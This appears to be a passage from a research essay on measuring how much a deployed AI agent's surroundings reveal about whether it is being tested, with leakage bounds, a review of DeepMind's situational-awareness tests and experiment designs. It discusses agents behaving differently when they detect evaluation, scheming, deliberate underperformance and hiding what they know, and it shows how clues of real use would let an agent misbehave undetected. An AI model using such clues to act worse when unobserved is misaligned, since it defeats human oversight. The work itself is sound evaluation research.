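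If evaluators knew V, they could use the result as a safety margin. For example, if an agent fails 2% of tests and D is 0.1, it fails at most 12% of real sessions. But judges like those in EvalDetectBench give only a lower limit on V. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that a model using the judge's score could behave differently by at least 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not set an upper limit on the difference.

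### A marker in one test in ten

Suppose a marker, such as the name of a testing tool in a file path, appears in 10% of tests and never in real use. If tests and real use are equally likely, an observer should guess "test" after seeing the marker and "real use" otherwise. The guess is right with probability 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so the largest gap is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. The mutual information is 0.036 nats, so Santos-Grueiro's bound is √0.072 ≈ 0.27, nearly three times the actual maximum.

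The bound is much closer to the exact limit when a clue gives only weak evidence, sometimes for a test and sometimes for a real session. If a login page is blue in 55% of tests and 45% of real sessions, the exact limit is again 0.10, and the bound is also 0.10 to two decimal places. The marker carries about seven times as much mutual information as the colour because it sometimes makes the agent certain which setting it is in, but the largest possible gap is the same for both.

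The limit applies to everything the agent observes before it acts, so it rises as clues accumulate. If each of 20 tool calls in a test had an independent 10% chance of showing the marker, the largest gap would be 0.88.

Clues that a session is real are more dangerous than clues that it is a test, although the formula gives the same result for both. If the marker appears in 10% of tests and never in real sessions, an agent that behaves well only when it sees the marker will fail the other 90% of tests, and the evaluators will soon notice. If the marker instead appears in 10% of real sessions and never in tests, the vulnerability, the mutual information and the largest gap are all unchanged, but an agent that misbehaves only when it sees the marker will pass every test, however many the evaluators run. Evaluators who try to make tests realistic should therefore add signs of real use to the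 tests as well as remove signs of testing.

### Possible and actual differences

The limit describes what an agent could do, and current models often do much less. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the difference in compliance was above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote about being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites contrary evidence from tests for scheming, in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed this reasoning.

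Santos-Grueiro tried to reduce the difference in behaviour between evaluation and deployment by removing the information that separates them. The method trains a model so that a small classifier reading its last layer can't distinguish the two. The experiments used two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, and three simple behaviours that depended on a cue in the prompt. In one, the model wrote code that deletes a database table if the prompt gave the year as 2026, but not otherwise.

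Training suppressed two of the three behaviours in Qwen but did not affect the one triggered by the year. In Llama, all three disappeared under moderate training but returned under stronger training. When Qwen was learning not to agree with users who believed in a flat Earth, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at about half the training strength needed to change Qwen's answers, so the cue had probably survived in a form the classifier could not detect. The theorem offers protection only if the information is gone, and, as with the probes discussed earlier, a classifier's failure does not establish that.

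### When tests are rare

So far tests and real sessions have been equally likely, but a widely used model spends nearly all its time in real use. Suppose only 1% of sessions are tests and the marker still appears in a tenth of them:

| | Half of sessions are tests | 1% are tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the marker | 5% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a test after the marker | 100% | 100% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.14 bits | 0.0015 bits |
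| Mutual information | 0.052 bits | 0.0067 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of the marker | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |
| Largest gap in behaviour | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Min-entropy leakage is close to zero because an observer who always guesses "real use" is already right 99% of the time, and the marker raises that accuracy only to 99.1%. But an observer who sees the marker goes from assigning a 1% probability to evaluation to being certain of it.

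The largest gap compares tests with real use and doesn't depend on how common each is. To calculate it from vulnerability, we have to use even odds whatever the true base rate. Putting a vulnerability of 99.1% into the formula would wrongly give a gap of 0.98. The mutual-information bound also requires even odds. With the mutual information for a base rate of 1%, it gives 0.097, which is less than the gap of 0.10 that the marker allows. Santos-Grueiro's proof assumes even odds, and an appendix notes that the constant changes otherwise, but the theorem is stated for any fixed base rate.

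A different gain function can capture what min-entropy leakage misses. One such function weights each correct answer by the reciprocal of its prior probability, as in the earlier medical example. Recognising a test is then worth 99 times as much as recognising real use, and the leakage returns to 0.14 bits.

To capture the certainty itself, the gain function has to penalize false alarms. If the agent gains 1 for correctly announcing a test, loses 99 for announcing one in real use, and gets 0 for staying silent, it should announce a test only when it is more than 99% sure. It stays silent without the marker but announces a test whenever the marker appears, so the marker raises its expected gain from 0 to 0.001. That increase equals the share of sessions in which the marker reveals a test, because the agent gains 1, the maximum, in each of them.

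The same gain function distinguishes between two readers that both have an AUROC of 0.89. One is always 89% accurate, and the other either identifies the session type with certainty or learns nothing. When 1% of sessions are tests, the first reader raises so many false alarms that only 7.6% of the sessions it flags are tests. An agent relying on it would never call a session a test and would gain nothing. The second reader still identifies 53% of tests with no false alarms, for an expected gain of 0.0053.

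## What a measurement of a deployed agent requires

An agent might discover more about its situation than whether a session is a test. Researchers have built broader tests of situational awareness, but these measure the model's abilities rather than how much its surroundings reveal.

### Current tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) covers self-knowledge, inferences about the situation, and action, much the same three parts as in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Uuk and colleagues treat the results as weak evidence against situational awareness in the models of the time. Scores correlated moderately with those on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. Uuk and colleagues also warn that such benchmarks cannot easily distinguish a model that knows about itself from one that has memorised the answers.

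An evaluator has to run an agent on tasks to find out what it learns while working. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran eleven such tests in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one called Max Tokens, in which a configuration file severely limits how much the agent can write at a time. The task requires a longer answer, so the agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration.

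Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven tests. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of almost 100% on three tests, including Max Tokens, that no other model had solved consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on others and stayed below the company's alert threshold.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a level for models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them significantly undermine human control unless the company adds safeguards. The framework defines situational awareness as a model's "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting".

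### What an outside review found

Google DeepMind had used the eleven tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument over three months and reported their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

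Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven tests follow one pattern, in which the model must infer that it can't finish the task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other involves finding information in logs. They therefore count about three distinct tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered three of the eleven, all of which appear to follow the configuration-file pattern, so it may have acquired one new skill rather than three.

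A more serious criticism is that the tests don't cover several ways a deployed agent may learn about its situation. Most of them last a single session, but an agent in use may learn from how its context is put together, from documents it retrieves, from memory, or gradually over many sessions. An operator can also supply the information directly, for example by giving the agent internal security documents, and then the agent hardly needs the ability to discover anything.

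Barrett and colleagues add that a model could understand its situation and still fail the tests because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. They conclude that the failures are only weak evidence that a model lacks the situational awareness that matters in deployment. Uuk and colleagues are more favourable, rating the tests' coverage of situational awareness as reasonable and calling the study the methodologically strongest they had assessed. The coverage rating looks too generous, because nine of the eleven tests are so alike.

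The information a deployment gives an agent is a property of the channel, so leakage can measure it separately from the model's ability. Neither the dataset nor DeepMind's tests make this separation, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied g-leakage to an agent's knowledge of its surroundings. Santos-Grueiro's limit on differences in behaviour is similar, but it uses mutual information and covers only whether a session is a test.

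### Choosing the situations

Suppose a company runs an online booking service and wants to measure what its coding agent can learn. Engineers assign the agent tickets, which are short written requests for changes. Some tickets ask it to delete old database records. The agent has a prompt, several tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. It may be running in a test harness (T), on a staging copy (S), or on the live system with low privileges (L) or administrator rights (P).

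The evaluator must decide how finely to divide these situations. If each action has the same gain in two situations, merging them leaves the g-leakage unchanged, because the formula depends only on their combined probability. When the agent chooses whether to delete records freely or ask first, T and S have the same gains, and so do L and P. Two situations, live and not live, are therefore enough for this decision, and the hostname's additive leakage is still 0.0775.

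Merging lowers the capacity because it averages rows of the channel, which reduces the largest entries in the columns. For the hostname, the capacity falls from 1.07 bits to 0.74. An evaluator who wants a limit that also covers unknown goals should therefore merge as little as possible.

Some labels are too coarse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that when Gemini detects that an environment is contrived, it may interpret it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences rather than an alignment test. This sometimes makes undesired actions more frequent. The company should therefore label tests of skill separately from tests of conduct if it runs both.

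A single label for the whole session can also be wrong about the fact that matters. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the session was an exercise, but the project's maintainer was a real person. The evaluator should define situations by the facts that the gains depend on, such as whether the records belong to real customers. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations, so the evaluator can use only a few.

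### Choosing the prior

The natural prior is the mix of situations in which the company actually uses the agent. The runs do not have to follow that mix. If only 1% of sessions are tests, 1,000 runs in the natural proportions would include about ten tests, too few to learn much from. The evaluator can instead run each situation equally often and apply the prior afterwards:

Expected gain = Σ p(x) × average gain in the runs from situation x

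The evaluator can calculate the agent's result under any prior from these averages, because the agent's behaviour in the recorded runs doesn't change with the prior. A trained classifier depends on the prior it was trained under, so when the prior changes, the evaluator has to adjust the classifier's probabilities or retrain it.

The agent also has expectations from training. To estimate them, the evaluator can give it the ticket without a hostname, tool results or memory, and see which situation it considers most likely or whether it asks before deleting. If the agent later sees a sandbox name and wrongly guesses staging, it may have ignored the name or started out almost certain that it was not in a test. Its guesses without the name help distinguish these explanations.

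Every run contains some clues, though. The ticket and any question about the situation are clues, and an empty environment can suggest to the agent that it is being tested. The evaluator should therefore try several wordings and several neutral environments and report how much the agent's answers vary.

### Building matched deployments

A matched deployment repeats the same job in each situation. For a given ticket, the evaluator copies the relevant code and records from the live system into the staging copy and the test harness, and the agent receives the same request and the same kinds of tools in all three. If tests contained mostly easy tickets and live sessions mostly hard ones, a classifier could learn to recognise the difficulty rather than the situation. EvalDetectBench had a similar imbalance, with chats more common among its tests.

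The live runs have to take place on the live system, because a simulated one is itself a test and may contain its own clues. To make the runs safe, the evaluator can stop each one when the agent tries to delete the records or asks for permission. The same stopping rule has to apply in every situation, and it works only for tickets that don't require changes to live data before that point.

The evaluator should keep any differences that the situation causes. Hostnames, permissions and file ages may differ because of where the agent is running, and making them identical would remove the leakage the company wants to measure. Other differences depend on habit. If engineers always run tests at night, the time is a useful clue for as long as they keep doing so. The evaluator could measure the leakage once with the usual schedule and once with matched times, to learn how much changing the schedule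 would reduce it.

All versions of a ticket must go into the same set, either the training data or the held-out data. If the evaluator splits them and uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, that example will often be the same ticket in another situation. The classifier will then often give the wrong answer, even when the context contains a clear clue.

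### Fixing the gains in advance

Because the choice of gain function can decide which tool appears to leak more, the evaluator should write the gains down before looking at any results. For this agent, a reasonable list is:

- naming the exact situation
- recognising a test
- deciding whether to delete the records or ask first
- the gains of an agent that wants to break a rule but avoid detection in a test.

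The numbers are uncertain too. Asking first was worth 0.6 in the running example, which means that the agent should delete freely even if there is a 39% chance that the records are live. Most companies would want more caution. The value of the hostname depends heavily on this number:

| Value of asking first | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Additive leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8275 | 0.0775 |
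| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The leakage is greatest when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between deleting and asking. It is very small when asking carries almost no penalty, because a cautious agent then does nearly as well without knowing where it is. The evaluator should specify a range of values in advance and report the leakage across it.

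### Withholding the prompt, the tools and the memory

To find out where the agent's information comes from, the evaluator can withhold each source and see what changes. Suppose the prompt lists the available tools, which reveals whether the agent has administrator rights. One tool returns a hostname, and the memory contains another hostname from an earlier session in the same situation. An ideal reader's chance of naming the situation then depends on what remains:

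| Sources available | Chance of naming the situation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Prompt | 0.625 |
| Tool | 0.6 |
| Memory | 0.6 |
| Prompt and tool | 0.6875 |
| Prompt and memory | 0.6875 |
| Tool and memory | 0.7025 |
| All three | 0.779 |

The prompt adds 12.5 percentage points when it is the only source, but 7.6 points when the reader already has the tool and the memory. Both figures are correct, so the company should publish the whole table. The table needs all eight rows because two sources can be conclusive together even when each is uninformative alone, like the coloured banner and the note that explained its meaning.

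The evaluator has to replace a withheld source with the same neutral text in every situation. Otherwise the agent could infer its situation from the replacement, as it could when the word "redacted" appeared only on the live system.

When using a trained classifier, the evaluator can delete a source from recorded contexts, without running the agent again, to measure how much information remains in what the agent collected. The evaluator needs new runs to see how the agent manages without the source, including whether it searches elsewhere to make up for it, because an agent with a different prompt may look up different things.

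Measuring the effect of memory requires two experiments. In the first, the agent keeps its notes from earlier sessions in the same situation, which shows how weak clues accumulate. In the second, the agent receives identical notes in every situation. These notes cannot reveal the situation on their own, but they may help the agent interpret what its tools return. Together, the experiments address the gap that Barrett and colleagues identified in single-session tests.

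### Reading out what the agent knows

For this company, the agent's choice to delete or ask is the most useful readout because it is what the company cares about. Both options are also easy to carry out, so a wrong choice is less likely to reflect poor technical skill than a failure to find and edit a configuration file would be.

The evaluator can copy each session just before the choice and ask the agent in the copy where it thinks it is, so that the question cannot affect the original run. If the answers are right but the choices are wrong, the agent can infer its situation but does not use what it could infer.

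Additional runs in which the prompt plainly states the true situation can help explain why an agent deletes records without asking. If the agent is told it is on the live system and still does so, it may lack the skill to apply that fact, it may not value the records as the company does, or it may doubt the statement. The evaluator should ask the agent in a copy of the session whether it believes the statement.

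### What to report

Suppose the agent recognises sandbox names but cannot tell generic names from production ones, and otherwise chooses as well as possible. For the original deletion task, the company could report these results:

| | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No clues | 0.75 |
| The agent with its hostname | 0.80 |
| An ideal reader of the same hostname | 0.8275 |
| The agent when told its situation | 0.90 |

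The hostname provides about half of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and the agent gets about two thirds of that half. To make the agent ask more reliably on the live system, the company could make the hostnames clearer or teach the agent to read them. It could also tell the agent where it is, which would help more than either.

In practice, the best trained classifier has to stand in for the ideal reader, and its score is a lower limit on the ideal reader's score. The agent also reads the same context, so if it scores higher than every classifier, its score is the better lower limit.

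The company should also report the capacity of any narrow interface, as a limit on how much the agent can learn through it. This limit is useful for a fact with many possible values, such as which customer the agent is working for, but not for the deletion task, where even perfect knowledge multiplies the expected gain by only 1.2.

### Counting the runs

For independent runs in the natural proportions, about 385 held-out runs give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Here each ticket appears once in each of the four situations, and the evaluator weights the results by the prior. The number of held-out tickets needed for the same margin is at most

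385 × [Σ p(x)² + r × (1 − Σ p(x)²)]

where r is the correlation between results on different versions of the same ticket. The sum of the squared priors is 0.34. If r is 0.2, the evaluator needs 183 tickets, or 732 runs. If results on the same ticket always agree, r is 1 and the number rises to 385 tickets, or 1,540 runs.

The number of training tickets is harder to predict. Fairoze and colleagues' classifiers stopped improving after 200–400 secrets in their simplest successful experiments, so 300 tickets is a plausible start. A full experiment might then look like this:

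| Part of the experiment | Tickets | Conditions | Runs in four situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier | 300 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Testing the classifier and agent with everything available | 200 | 1 | 800 |
| Testing the agent with sources withheld | 200 | 7 | 5,600 |
| Testing the agent when told its situation | 200 | 1 | 800 |
| Total | | | 8,400 |

The greatest obstacle is probably that half of these runs take place on the live system. A company could keep only one of the agent's seven withholding conditions, the one with no sources, and still separate the agent's use of its context from what it brings from training. This would need 3,600 runs. The company could still compare the sources for a trained classifier by editing the recordings.

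Even the full experiment is too small to measure minor contributions. With 200 held-out tickets, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the difference between two conditions has a margin of up to 7. The prompt's contribution of 7.6 points would barely exceed that. Reducing the margin on each accuracy to 2 points would take more than 1,100 held-out tickets. A study of memory over ten sessions would need roughly ten times as many runs for each memory condition.

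### Would a plain accuracy score do as well?

Accuracy is sometimes a sufficient measure. If n situations are equally likely and the agent only has to name the right one, the min-entropy leakage is log (n × accuracy), which adds no information once n and the accuracy are known. A company that only wants to know whether its agent can recognise a test should report the accuracy and the score for guessing without clues.

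Gain functions are worth the extra work when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, the ranking of the hostname and the privilege check changes between identifying the situation and deciding whether to delete records, so a company that considered only accuracy could restrict the wrong tool.

A good compromise is to publish how often the agent took each action in each situation. Anyone could then assume other priors, assign other values to the actions, and calculate the agent's average gain. The result would apply only to the agent as the company tested it, because an agent that knew the stakes had changed might choose differently.

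### Facts the experiment leaves out

An experiment can measure leakage only about facts that vary between its runs. The booking company can vary the machine and the permissions, but every run takes place at the same company with the same model. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much the context reveals about the company's identity, even though AISI's agent worked out which institute was running it.

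If several companies pooled their runs, the company's identity could be treated like any other situation. An evaluator can also look for facts missing from their list by asking the agent, in copied sessions, to find out and describe everything it can about its surroundings, as AISI did. Any surprising answer could be tested in the next experiment. A narrow interface doesn't need this search, because its capacity bounds the leakage about every fact. With free text, a low leakage figure covers only the facts on the evaluator's list.

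### Clues that the evaluator creates

Copying a live job into a test harness can leave traces, such as file dates that all fall within the same minute. Evaluators do not always avoid them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini recognised some simulated scenarios as evaluations, which typically made it act more safely but sometimes led it to misbehave.

Traces left by preparing a staging copy are part of the leakage the company wants to measure if it builds its ordinary tests the same way, but they inflate the result if they exist only because of the experiment. To check for them, the evaluator can have two teams independently prepare the same staging copy and train a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Both versions present the same situation, so any accuracy above chance comes from differences in preparation. If the classifier does no better than chance,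 that is some evidence against such differences, but the agent may notice something the classifier misses. The check also cannot detect a trace that both teams leave on every copy and that never appears on the live system.

### An agent that hides what it knows

Barrett and colleagues object that a model with even modest strategic awareness would be able to do badly on tests of that awareness on purpose, and would have an incentive to. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

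Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on a model's outputs may teach it to conceal that it knows it is being tested, because the training can penalise the model for saying so but not for knowing it. They give no experiment showing that this happens.

Measuring the context separately is a partial defence against an agent that conceals what it has learned, because a trained classifier will not deliberately underperform. If the classifier can identify the live system and the agent appears unable to, the evaluator knows that the information was there and can investigate further. If the interface is narrow, its capacity limits what the agent can learn through it, whether or not the agent is honest. But if the context is free text and the classifier also fails, the agent may still have found a clue and be concealing it, and more runs cannot rule this out.

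No practical number of runs can establish that an agent is extremely safe. Barrett and colleagues write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing behaviour alone. If an agent made no dangerous choice in 8,400 independent runs, its true rate could still be about one in 2,800, even assuming it behaves the same when nobody is measuring it.
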